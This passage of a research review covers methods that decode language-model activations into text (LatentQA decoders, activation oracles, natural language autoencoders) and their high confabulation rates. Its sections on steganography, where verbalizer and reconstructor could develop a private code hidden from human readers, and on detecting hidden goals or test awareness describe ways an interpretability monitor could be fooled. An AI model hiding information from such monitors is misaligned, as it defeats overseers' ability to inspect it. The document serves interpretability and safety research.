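The decoder did beat both text-based methods on the two questions about athletes, by a statistically significant 7 or 8 points. It may have read some information from the activations, but the gap could also come from the 20-token limit. A wordy model may not reach its answer within that limit, whereas LatentQA training teaches a decoder to answer briefly. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the answering model on a text form of the LatentQA data. The fine-tuned model matched the decoder on three tasks but fell well behind on the others, scoring 0.39 on the athlete's sport. So the choice of answering model affects the scores about as much as having the activations does.

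Li and colleagues compared rebuilt text with untrained patching on single activations. Patching scored higher on several tasks, but the scoring again counted its best target layer, so it had 32 attempts at each question. With one attempt, its accuracy fell to between 0.06 and 0.16, and rebuilt text did better on at least five of the six tasks.

An inverter might include some of the subject model's conclusions in the text it reconstructs. Li and colleagues consider this unlikely because they trained their inverters to reproduce the input exactly.

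*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) turns this control into a method. Its inverter rebuilds the text from the activation at the last token without seeing any question, and a separate model then answers questions from the rebuilt text alone. The inverter trains first on plain reconstruction and then on preferences between outputs. A researcher can compare the rebuilt text with the original and find invented details before anyone draws a conclusion from them. However, the answering model never has access to the activation, so it cannot report anything the subject model worked out unless the inverter included it in the rebuilt text.

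A decoder can also take its answer from the question. Li and colleagues gave a decoder the activations for the New Zealand coin and added to the question that the currency must be the shekel. The decoder replied that it was "indeed the Shekel". When the question said only that the currency might be the forint, the decoder answered correctly. Rewording a question without changing its meaning also affected accuracy, and one paraphrase lowered it by as much as 60% on the dish question.

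### PersonaQA

To test whether a decoder can report information that only the subject model has, Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a dataset of invented people. The original version has 72 people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews about each person, about 36,000 texts in total. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the subject model, but not the decoder, on these texts. During the test, the subject model processes only "My name is" followed by the person's name, so its input contains none of the facts.

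The dataset has three variants, which differ in how easily the decoder could guess:

| Variant | Sample person | Country | Favourite sport | What a guess from the name achieves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PersonaQA | Mohammad Aziz | Pakistan | Cricket | Often right, because the facts fit stereotypes |
| PersonaQA-Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz | France | Skiing | Right only by accident |
| PersonaQA-Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna | Veloria | Zephyrball | Never right, because the names and facts are made up |

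On the plain variant, the decoder for Llama named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for a text-only control. With Ministral the figures were 100% and 3%. On the shuffled variant, the Llama decoder's accuracy was 3% on countries and at most 8% on any attribute. On the fantasy variant, the decoder, untrained patching and the control all scored zero on every attribute, with both subject models. These results suggest that the decoders' lead over the control on the plain variant did not come from privileged information.

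Li and colleagues then scored the decoder's answers in the shuffled case against the original, stereotypical facts, which were now wrong. The subject model had learned, for example, that Mohammad Aziz comes from France. The decoder's answers about country matched the original facts 94% of the time. So the decoder was recovering the name and guessing from it, as the objection predicts, even when the subject model had learned something else.

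Patching seemed to do better on the shuffled variant, with 24% on favourite sport and 27% on favourite game. But there are few common sports and games, and patching again had 32 attempts. When Li and colleagues gave an ordinary Llama only the text and 32 attempts, it got 19% on both.

I think the 94% result is the most convincing evidence in the paper, and the zeros are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues verified that the subject model had learned the fantasy facts. When it was asked to complete sentences about, for example, where a person is from, it was right 86% of the time on countries and 50% on board games, while the original model scored zero throughout. This shows that the facts are in the weights and that the model can produce them when a prompt requires them. But the decoder received activations from a prompt that requires none of them. The subject model may never have retrieved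 a favourite drink to process "My name is Gravos Brixuna", in which case even a perfectly faithful decoder could not have reported one.

The fantasy variant also tests vocabulary, because the decoder must produce a word it has never seen, "Zephyrball", to get the sport right. Karvonen and colleagues used only the shuffled design when they rebuilt the dataset, partly because its answers are ordinary words. Their version has 100 people and 50,000 texts. They shuffled each attribute separately, so a person's food, sport and country no longer belong together. Their activation oracles scored higher than the first results, which were near zero, but still scored low on the open models.

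### What a decoder shows by recovering the input

A decoder that only recovers the input text still shows which parts of that text the subject model has kept. Li and colleagues accept this, and say that tests like the six fact tasks can diagnose whether the model has lost information about the input during processing. For example, the inverter could rebuild a film-release phrase from the last token's activation at layer 15, but could not recover the correct date.

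Recovering the input can be useful when the reader doesn't have all of it. Pan and colleagues told Llama to pretend to be a famous person, gave it ordinary requests, and passed the decoder only the activations from the user's messages. GPT-4 then had to pick the person from a list, using either the decoder's answers or the full dialogue, which included Llama's replies but not the instruction. With the decoder's answers, GPT-4 was 18.7 percentage points more accurate on a list of 25 scientists and 2.7 points more accurate on an easier list that mixed scientists, politicians and fictional characters. In one dialogue, Llama played Claude Shannon and hinted that it was a codebreaker, which fits Alan Turing just as well. The decoder's answers gave more precise information about Shannon.

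The instruction was part of the subject model's input, so in Li and colleagues' terms the decoder only recovered input. The output still gave a reader of the conversation information they did not have, but an auditor who can see the system prompt would learn nothing new from it.

Karvonen and colleagues offer a different reply, based on how the oracle is trained. In their neighbouring-text task, the tokens to predict never overlap with the tokens whose activations the oracle receives. They argue that the oracle therefore has to use information encoded in the activations and can't simply reproduce the tokens they came from. This does rule out the crudest shortcut, in which the oracle learns only to identify the word at each position. To predict "The airline lost my" from the activation at "suitcase", for example, it has to extract information that attention brought there from earlier positions.

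But the oracle still extracts the input text. Predicting earlier tokens, which makes up about half of the examples in the largest part of the mixture, is input reconstruction. Predicting later tokens is more interesting because the subject model's own predictions would help, but the oracle could also recover the earlier text and continue it with its own ability as a language model. So the task requires the oracle to read activations in detail, but not to read anything that the subject model added. Even so, the full mixture usually did best, so the skill of reading activations seems to carry over to some extent.

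The user-attribute work provides some evidence that a decoder follows the subject model even when the model is wrong. Choi and colleagues tested their decoder on real conversations from PRISM, a dataset in which users had reported their own gender. The decoder's answers matched the users' actual gender 61% of the time and the subject model's revealed belief 73% of the time. Asking the subject model directly gave 56% accuracy on actual gender. A decoder that was only good at inferring gender from text wouldn't be expected to match the model's guesses more often than the truth, unless it shared the subject model's stereotypes and so made the same mistakes. These figures can't rule that out.

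### What a test of a decoder needs

A test needs a control that receives the text and the same question but no activations. The control should have the same output format and number of attempts as the decoder. In the plain PersonaQA, Ministral scored 3% on countries mostly because it refused or gave replies longer than 20 tokens, and this weak control made the decoder's 100% look like evidence that it was reading information from the activations.

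For some uses, the control might be to ask the subject model directly. Karvonen and colleagues had Qwen3-8B describe the film *Her* in as much detail as possible, and found three errors among fourteen details. They then gave an oracle the activations from individual tokens and asked whether the model was confident that the statement was accurate. The oracle flagged three statements, two of which were errors. Asking Qwen3-8B follow-up questions worked about as well, so they did not pursue the idea. The evidence is anecdotal because it comes from one film, but comparing the oracle with direct questioning was the right test.

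A test also needs facts that the subject model has and the decoder lacks. Fine-tuning is the usual way to create them. Li and colleagues also suggest using models with different training cut-off dates, so that one model's training data covers events that the other's doesn't. They further propose collecting inputs on which the two models normally give different answers, then checking whether the decoder changes its answer when it receives the subject model's activations. This design seems especially useful because it needs no invented facts and the decoder's answer without the activations serves as the control.

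Finally, the experimenter has to check that the facts are present in the activations the decoder receives, and not just somewhere in the weights. Li and colleagues did this with a linear probe on a larger fantasy dataset of 200 people, with at most ten possible answers per attribute. The probe averaged about 25% accuracy on people it had not been trained on, compared with roughly 10% for guessing among ten equally common answers. Some of the information is therefore available at that layer and token, but it is unclear how much, because a probe trained on only 160 people, with 4,096 numbers per person, probably misses a good deal.

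## Learning to describe activations by reconstructing them

The training answers in the previous section mostly came from text the researchers already had, so a decoder could score well by recovering that text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is trained on reconstruction instead. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the description scores, much like checking a translation by having someone else translate it back.

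For the activation at the full stop of "The airline lost my suitcase.", the second model has a fair chance of producing a vector near the original from the description "a customer complaining about lost luggage", but almost no chance from "a recipe for onion soup". We can tell which description is better by comparing the reconstructions with the original, without understanding the activation's 4,096 numbers.

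An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a restricted code and then rebuilds the input from that code. In a sparse autoencoder the code is a short list of active features, and in an NLA it is English text.

At least three groups had this idea independently. In 2023 the AI safety researchers Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed such an architecture, which they called a Consistency Lens. In March 2026 Slava Chalnev trained a working pair of models under the name Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles. Two months later, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) described NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They credit the 2023 proposal in their acknowledgements, and Roger advised them early in the project.

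### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call an explanation. It has the same architecture as the subject model and receives a fixed prompt asking for four or five short snippets that describe a vector. The code multiplies the activation by a large constant, chosen to make it much longer than an ordinary token embedding, and substitutes it for the embedding of one special token in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the extra length lets the vector pass through the verbalizer's early layers with little change until it reaches layers that can interpret it. Activation oracles instead scale the activation to match the length of the vector already at the placeholder.

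The reconstructor turns the explanation $z$ back into a vector. It is a copy of the subject model that stops at the layer the activation came from, so for an activation from layer 20 it has only the first 20 layers. It processes the explanation inside another fixed prompt, and the code takes its activation at the last token. This vector comes from processing a description of a text rather than the text itself, so a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) converts it into the kind of vector the text itself would produce. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the two kinds of vector as occupying different regions of the same space.

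Training minimises the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(h)}\left[\,\|h - AR(z)\|^2\,\right]$$

$AV(h)$ is the verbalizer's probability distribution over explanations of $h$, and $AR(z)$ is the vector that the reconstructor builds from an explanation $z$. The average runs over activations from a large collection of text and over the explanations that the verbalizer might write for each. The code first scales every activation to length 1.

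This formula doesn't require $z$ to be true, or even to be in English. NLA explanations are readable because of two other parts of the procedure, the warm start and a penalty for drifting away from it.

### The warm start

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried starting both models as plain copies of the subject model. The verbalizer had never received a mid-layer activation in place of a token embedding, so it wrote nonsense. Some of these runs ended up producing garbled text even though reconstruction kept improving.

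They now begin with ordinary supervised training. They cut passages off at random points and save the subject model's activation at the last token of each. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the same passage and writes a summary listing the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

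One passage, about the arrest of Korean officials in 1519, ends mid-name at "Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary includes the need to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty first, the formal style of a historical chronicle, and the story's move from the arrests to a cabinet meeting the next day.

The method still uses labels at the start, and like most of the labels in the previous section, they come from the input text. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) describes a narrower gain, which is that after the supervised start, reinforcement learning needs no label for each explanation the verbalizer writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt to Claude "deliberately leads the witness", because it asks what a model must be thinking and not just what the passage is about. They expect this to introduce unknown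 biases, which they tried to limit by using mostly ordinary text. With chat transcripts, Claude might have put its own ideas about an assistant's thoughts into the summaries. The verbalizer keeps the form of these summaries, short paragraphs with topic headings, through the rest of training.

### One training step

After the warm start, the two models train together. Each step has the same parts:

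1. The code draws a batch of activations, and the verbalizer writes several explanations for each.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds an activation from every explanation, and the code measures the errors.
3. The reconstructor's parameters move slightly in the direction that reduces those errors.
4. The verbalizer's parameters change so that explanations with small errors become more likely.

The reconstructor is trained by regression, with the explanation as input and the original activation as the target. The verbalizer samples its explanation one word at a time, and gradients can't pass back through the sampling, so it is trained with reinforcement learning instead. This only requires a score for the finished text, which here is the negative of the reconstruction error.

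For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use GRPO, an algorithm that compares explanations of the same activation with one another. Suppose the verbalizer writes four explanations with squared errors of 0.12, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.18. The average is 0.15, so the update makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. Comparing within the group matters because some activations are harder to describe than others, so an error of 0.15 might be excellent for one and poor for another. The reconstructor stays fixed within a step but has improved slightly by the next. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a small version for the open model Qwen3-8B that uses 500 steps and eight explanations per activation.

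The verbalizer's actual reward is the negative logarithm of the error, so halving the error raises the reward by the same amount whether it falls from 0.30 to 0.15 or from 0.10 to 0.05. The researchers added the logarithm because Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, produces a few activations of very large length, whose errors outweighed the rest. The code now scales every activation to length 1, so the logarithm is no longer needed for this. In informal experiments, training without it was slower but produced better writing at the same reconstruction quality.

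The last ingredient is a penalty on the verbalizer for moving away from its warm-started version:

$$\text{maximise}\quad r(h,z) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(AV_\phi \,\|\, AV_{\text{init}}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the current verbalizer $AV_\phi$ gives every next word the same probability as the warm-started one, $AV_{\text{init}}$. If a word's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.5, that word alone contributes $0.5 \times \ln 50$, or about 2. An odd string of symbols that helped the reconstructor would therefore incur a large penalty, because the warm-started verbalizer would almost never have written it. The penalty keeps the text fluent, but it is no larger for fluent false statements than for fluent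 true ones.

### Fraction of variance explained

A raw error of 0.15 is hard to judge without knowing how different the activations are from one another. Researchers therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

The denominator is the error of a baseline that ignores the explanation and always predicts the average activation $\bar{h}$. If the baseline's error is 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, then FVE is $1 - 0.15/0.50 = 0.70$, meaning the NLA's error is 70% lower than the baseline's. An FVE of 0 means that the explanations did not improve on the baseline, and 1 means that the reconstruction is perfect.

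*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) relates the error to cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. If both vectors have length 1, the squared distance between them is $2(1 - \cos)$, so an error of 0.15 is a cosine of 0.925. This is much higher than the FVE of 0.70, but with a baseline error of 0.50, always answering in the average direction would already reach a cosine of about 0.71.

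The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Training by reconstruction raised the FVE of the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to between 0.6 and 0.8. In the example above, the error would fall from 0.30–0.35 to 0.10–0.20. Each doubling of the number of training steps raises FVE by roughly the same amount. The open models reach similar levels. The model card for *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, a verbalizer that reads layer 20 of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, lists an FVE of 0.752 on the mixture of web text and chats it trained on.

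FVE weights each direction by how much activations vary along it. Topic and writing style probably account for much of that variation. A representation of the user as lying may account for very little, so an explanation could omit it and score almost as well.

### Gains on the five evaluations

To test whether better reconstruction brings more informative explanations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five evaluations with known answers. In each, a grader had to infer from the explanations something the activation should contain. In one evaluation, which Bazzani and Mossing describe, the subject model processes about 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marks one option. The square always marks the right answer in some transcripts and always a wrong one in others, and the explanation should make clear which.

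Scores rose during training on all five evaluations for all three Claude models, but some of the gains were small. On the Classification evaluation, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the missing information may not be in the activation or may be hard to put into words, or that the evaluation may be noisy. The verbalizer had also learned enough from Claude's summaries to score 83% before any training by reconstruction.

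Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the two smaller models throughout training but still did best on four of the five evaluations. FVE can therefore track the progress of one NLA, but it is a poor way to rank NLAs for different subject models. The three training runs also had different budgets.

These evaluations have the same weakness that Li and colleagues found in tests of earlier decoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a language model given the full input would probably score high on all of them. The evaluations can show that one version of a verbalizer is better than another, but not that either version reports anything beyond the input text.

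### Reading an explanation

One case study prompts Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model tends to finish with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers applied the NLA to the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

| What the explanation claims | Comparison with the prompt |
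| --- | --- |
| The text is a playful poem that builds to a punchline | Close: the prompt announces a rhyming couplet |
| The next line may be something like "For that is the habit of a rabbit" | The word "rabbit" has not appeared yet |
| An earlier heading was "Foolish poetry!" and somebody asked for help with rhymes | Neither is in the prompt |
| The last token is "rabbit", followed by a new line | The new line is there, but the words before it are "grab it" |

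Much of this explanation is wrong if read literally, including the invented phrase about a white jacket mentioned earlier. But "rabbit" appears in all five of its snippets, which suggests that the model had already chosen the rhyme. The explanation alone can't establish that, because the verbalizer might have inferred the rabbit from "carrot" and "grab it" itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list such extra inferences among the method's limitations. They got better evidence by changing the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation and feeding the difference back into Opus 4.6, which changed its rhyme about half the time.

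Anthropic says its researchers read explanations for themes rather than single claims, and try to confirm a finding with another method before relying on it. They give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, and they check statements about the input against the input itself. For one text on Korean historical records, the NLA was right about the general subject but named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention.

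This kind of reading is rather laborious, but nobody has to think of the right question first. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the explanations described the user as a Russian speaker well before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine a question to an activation oracle that would have revealed this.

### A private code and verbatim copying

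Since the objective rewards only reconstruction, the two models could in principle develop a private code, in which the text looks meaningless or harmless to a person but contains the information the reconstructor needs. Researchers call this steganography.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the explanations hid information in a code by altering them before the reconstructor received them. They shuffled the snippets, paraphrased them and translated them into French. If the information lay in peculiar wording or in the order of the snippets, reconstruction should have become much worse. FVE dropped only a little, and the gap between original and altered explanations did not widen during training. Removing contradictory claims to make the text coherent and condensing everything into two or three sentences each lowered FVE substantially, and those gaps may have grown late in training.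 Both changes discard content, so a loss is expected.

The tests are good evidence against a code hidden in the wording of the text. They would be less likely to catch a convention in which a false detail stands for something else, because a paraphrase or a French translation would preserve the detail. For example, if mentioning a white jacket reliably helped the reconstructor represent amateur writing, any alteration that kept the meaning would also keep the jacket.

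Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think they have not seen a code mainly because the warm start makes training begin from coherent summaries. Writing quality still falls steadily during training. Kantamneni, one of the paper's lead authors, has said it would be reasonable to try adding the rewording tests to the training loop as a precaution. This would make a code based on exact wording useless from the start.

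The verbalizer could also copy out the input. This would work very well, because the reconstructor consists of the subject model's own early layers and could nearly repeat the computation that produced the activation. The explanation would be accurate and readable, but useless to anyone who already had the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say these NLAs cannot copy the whole input, because an explanation has fewer than 500 tokens and the activations come from longer texts. They do see explanations that quote whole sentences from the input. The length limit protects against copying less than it seems to, since the last few hundred tokens probably determine most of what an activation contains. Bazzani and Mossing's results from their NLAs for Qwen3-8B fit this concern. Late in training, the explanations became worse at revealing the historical period of a book or the technique behind a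 maths answer, even as reconstruction continued to improve. They suggest that details that help reconstruction more may replace those that help it little, and they name repeating the input as one of the objective's degenerate solutions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that both failures could still emerge with enough optimisation.

Reconstructing a single layer also limits what the verbalizer is rewarded for describing. Bazzani and Mossing gave their verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once, and in another version they added a learned summary of earlier positions. This improved the explanations on several tests. But the reconstructor still had to rebuild only layer 24, so the verbalizer got no reward for describing anything at other layers that didn't help predict layer 24.

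### Chalnev's less optimistic verdict

Chalnev's system follows the same plan on a smaller scale, with Qwen3-8B as the subject model.

| | Chalnev | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer read | Middle | About two-thirds of the way up for the main Claude NLAs |
| Warm start | About 50,000 question-answering and neighbouring-text examples | Summaries written by Claude |
| Reward | Cosine similarity | Negative logarithm of the error |
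| Penalty for moving away from | The original model | The warm-started verbalizer |
| Length of a description | 128 tokens | Up to about 500 tokens |

Chalnev judged that the descriptions were often plausible but very lossy, and that they were usually guesses about the surrounding text rather than good accounts of the activation. For example, when a word problem had Alice giving apples to Bob, the description had Sarah giving away marbles, which kept the structure of the event but changed the details.

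The rebuilt vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the originals. In the FVE example above, that similarity would give an error of 0.40 and an FVE of only 0.20, though the actual FVE depends on how much Qwen3-8B's activations vary.

The descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites the result as the earliest evidence that this kind of training produces text that identifies activations without describing them.

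The descriptions did worse in comparisons with linear probes. For sentiment, a probe on the last token's activation was right 88.5% of the time, against 72.5% for a language model that judged from the description. For identifying the language of a text, the probe scored 99.5% and the descriptions 50.7%, about chance. Training on text in several languages raised the descriptions' score to 78.5%. When the subject model had just processed a multiplication with a two-digit answer, the description never contained the exact answer, although a probe could recover its first digit every time, so the activation held information that the decoder failed to express.

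Chalnev suspected that the warm start determines what reconstruction training reinforces. A decoder that starts out guessing the original text will get better at guessing it, and the reconstructor will learn to rely on those guesses, whereas a decoder that starts out writing descriptions should get better at describing. This may partly explain why Anthropic's explanations seem more useful, since its warm start used summaries, but the two projects also differ in model size, description length and training budget.

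## Why good reconstruction does not make a description true

An NLA scores each description by how closely the activation rebuilt from it matches the original. This score does not measure truth, so an auditor cannot trust a description just because its reconstruction is close. There is a reasonable argument that close reconstruction should indicate truth. The reconstructor receives only the text, so a false statement should mislead it and raise the error. Over thousands of training steps, the verbalizer should then learn to leave false statements out, and a description that reconstructs well should be mostly true.

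The information used to rebuild an activation has to come from the text. But a text can contain enough information for this without describing the activation correctly, and many false statements hardly raise the reconstruction error. In the normal training runs that researchers have checked, descriptions did not become more accurate as reconstruction improved.

### Two things a claim can be true of

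Suppose a verbalizer describes the activation at the end of "The airline lost my suitcase." A claim in the description can match the sentence but not what the subject model represents at that point, or the reverse.

| Claim | Does the sentence support it? | Is it true of the model's state? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody's luggage is missing | Yes | Almost certainly |
| The writer chose "suitcase" over "bag" | Yes | Only if the activation still contains the exact word |
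| The writer is American | No | Yes, if the model has assumed it |
| The text mentions a white jacket | No | Almost certainly not |

Anyone who has the text can check whether a description fits it, but checking whether the description fits the model's state is much harder. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Kevin Denamganaï separates truths about the input, truths that the activation determines, and truths about the whole computation, such as what the model plans. Researchers can check only the truths about the input without already knowing what the model's hidden state contains.

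The confabulation rates in this section cover only claims about the input. If a verbalizer invents quotations, an auditor has little reason to trust its claims about the model's plans. But a claim with no support in the input can still be true of the model, as the claims about a rabbit in the carrot couplet probably were.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

A description is sufficient if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. Šekrst and Geld contrast this with faithfulness, which requires the activation to play the role in producing the model's output that the description gives it. In their example, a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and its explanation lists those words and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the remark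 about bad news would leave the reconstruction score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new wording shifted the rebuilt vector.

Šekrst and Geld take another example from earlier interpretability work on Claude Haiku 3.5. When researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model represented Texas before it answered "Austin". When they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, it answered "Sacramento". Both "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" refer to Texas, but only the first shows how the model reached Texas. If a reconstructor recovered nothing except Texas, the two descriptions would score equally. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that real reconstructors respond to more than that, so the example illustrates a possibility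 without measuring how often it happens.

One objection is that words about a model's reasoning do affect the rebuilt vector. In a toy experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the NLA's explanation to say that even numbers were penalised, then steered the model with the difference between the two rebuilt vectors, and it gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld answer that the edited word points the reconstructor to a different region of activation space, and that only the model's behaviour afterwards shows what the state does. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't fit their conclusion that the score is "completely insensitive" to claims about what an activation does, because the score drops if a false claim moves the vector away from the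 original. They have shown that the score is an unreliable check on such claims.

Šekrst and Geld also question the standard advice to treat NLA explanations as hypotheses and confirm them by another method. This works for rhymes and malformed training data, but less well for hidden goals or strategic deception, where a production model contains no planted answer to compare with. Anthropic found, for instance, that explanations mention being tested more often on test transcripts than on ordinary traffic, and less often when the prompts are more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state follows this difference, but it might represent how artificial the prompts sound, which would produce the same pattern without the model believing that it is being tested.

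### How much a single false claim costs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor could identify false claims in explanations. They applied the Opus 4.6 NLA to ordinary text, and Claude Haiku 4.5 split each explanation into checkable claims about the text and judged them. The researchers then deleted the claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. Deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, as the argument for reconstruction predicts. Among false claims, deleting one related to the text raised the error more than deleting an unrelated one. Both effects were noisy, and they conclude that the reconstructor is only a weak check on individual claims.

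Šekrst and Geld interpret this result as evidence that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text. On average, true claims are closest, related falsehoods come next, and unrelated falsehoods are furthest away. To separate truth from closeness, an experiment needs false claims that are about as close to the text as the true ones.

Denamganaï built such claims using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and real chatbot conversations. A language model changed one claim in each explanation while keeping almost every word the same. In one case it changed "trademark" to "copyright" and left the other eight claims as they were. The reconstructor then turned both versions into vectors, and the version whose vector was closer to the real activation won the comparison.

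The original explanation beat explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against copies of itself with one claim changed, it won only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That figure comes from 35 conversations and has a 95% interval of about 47% to 73%. On average, changing one claim increased the angle between the rebuilt and real activations by 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that was supposed to keep every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. An explanation with a false claim in the original wording therefore tends to score better than a light paraphrase of the true explanation.

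The 60.2% is probably not pure chance. When Denamganaï swapped single words mechanically, without aiming to falsify a claim, the original won between 48 and 51% of the time. The reconstructor therefore seems weakly sensitive to meaning. Denamganaï had predicted that fluent falsehoods would be harder to reject than mechanical swaps, not easier.

A more serious problem is that the design treats the NLA's own explanation as the true one. Other researchers have found that most of the claims made by a released NLA for this subject model are unsupported. Some rivals may therefore have replaced one false claim with another, and no judge of truth could do better than chance on those. Denamganaï acknowledges this assumption, but the high confabulation rate makes it more damaging than it would be for an accurate verbalizer.

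*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports a larger audit. The audit's score is 0 when a rebuilt vector is no closer to its own activation than to a random one, and 1 for a perfect match. Explanations from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA scored 0.84. Dingeto then had a language model replace 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with false ones. Only 2.1% of the replacements lowered the score by more than 0.05, while 4.2% lowered it by more than 0.02 and 1.6% by more than 0.10.

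The other 98% of the claims are not necessarily false, because the audit measures whether the reconstruction depends on a claim, and a true claim can make no difference to it. The 2% is also a lower bound, because the test often misses information that the activation encodes. In a control where Dingeto knew that the activation encoded a certain topic, the method recovered it only 28% of the time. The result also depends heavily on careful editing. An alternative editing model often rewrote the text around a claim along with the claim, which made claims look about seven times as important as they were.

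In Dingeto's other tests, paraphrasing the explanations lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.75, masking function words such as "the" and "of" lowered it to 0.72, and masking content words lowered it to 0.04. So the reconstruction depends on the general meaning of the explanation, and hardly at all on any particular name or number.

Many of the details may not be in the activation. At a single position, a probe could recover specific facts about a third as well as it could recover the general topic. A verbalizer that learned to write detailed summaries during its warm start will still write details when it has little information to base them on, and according to Dingeto's audit, training rarely penalises it for wrong guesses.

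### How often descriptions are wrong about the text

Claims about a text's general subject are much more reliable than claims about its details. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' analysis, roughly 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's thematic claims were true, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Even false claims were usually related to the subject. The researchers also applied the NLA to the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims made at the final token were more likely to be true if they had also appeared at the earlier ones.

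This is why Anthropic advises looking for recurring themes. Recurrence is a limited check, though, because neighbouring activations are similar and a verbalizer biased towards "amateur poetry" may produce that description at all ten.

The highest rates come from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, in which Lek, Xia and colleagues examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They gave a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the source text and the explanation. It split the explanation into claims and marked each one as supported if the source stated or implied it, contradicted if the source conflicted with it, and unsupported otherwise.

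| Subject model of the released NLA | Contradicted or unsupported claims | Share of the text they occupy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% |

In one example, the source text says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of a man whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveys that the text is about somebody's real name, but it gives the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

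Lek and colleagues excluded predictions about what comes next and claims about hidden computation, so their rates, like those of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, cover only claims checkable against the input. "Unsupported" is also a broad category, since it includes any guess that the text neither confirms nor rules out.

Using only these explanations, DeepSeek could still pick the true continuation of a text out of ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. An explanation can therefore narrow down which text the model was reading even if three quarters of its claims lack support. Šekrst and Geld describe this distinction between sufficiency and truth.

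### Verbalizers that start from false summaries

If reconstruction rewarded truth, it should correct a verbalizer that starts out saying false things. An experiment on the effect of the warm start, which Lek and colleagues cite, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B. For the warm start, the experimenters had Claude write nonsense that was related to the text but false, instead of accurate summaries. For a notice about a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

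After the warm start, the NLA trained on false summaries had an FVE of 0.33 and a normally trained one had 0.61. By the end of reconstruction training, they had reached 0.68 and 0.70. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims in both NLAs' explanations on 1,000 new texts, counting a claim as implausible if it was false or nonsensical as a description of the text. Reconstruction training had raised the share of plausible claims only from 0.08% to 0.7% in the NLA that started with false summaries. In the normally trained NLA, the share fell from 21% to 7.6%.

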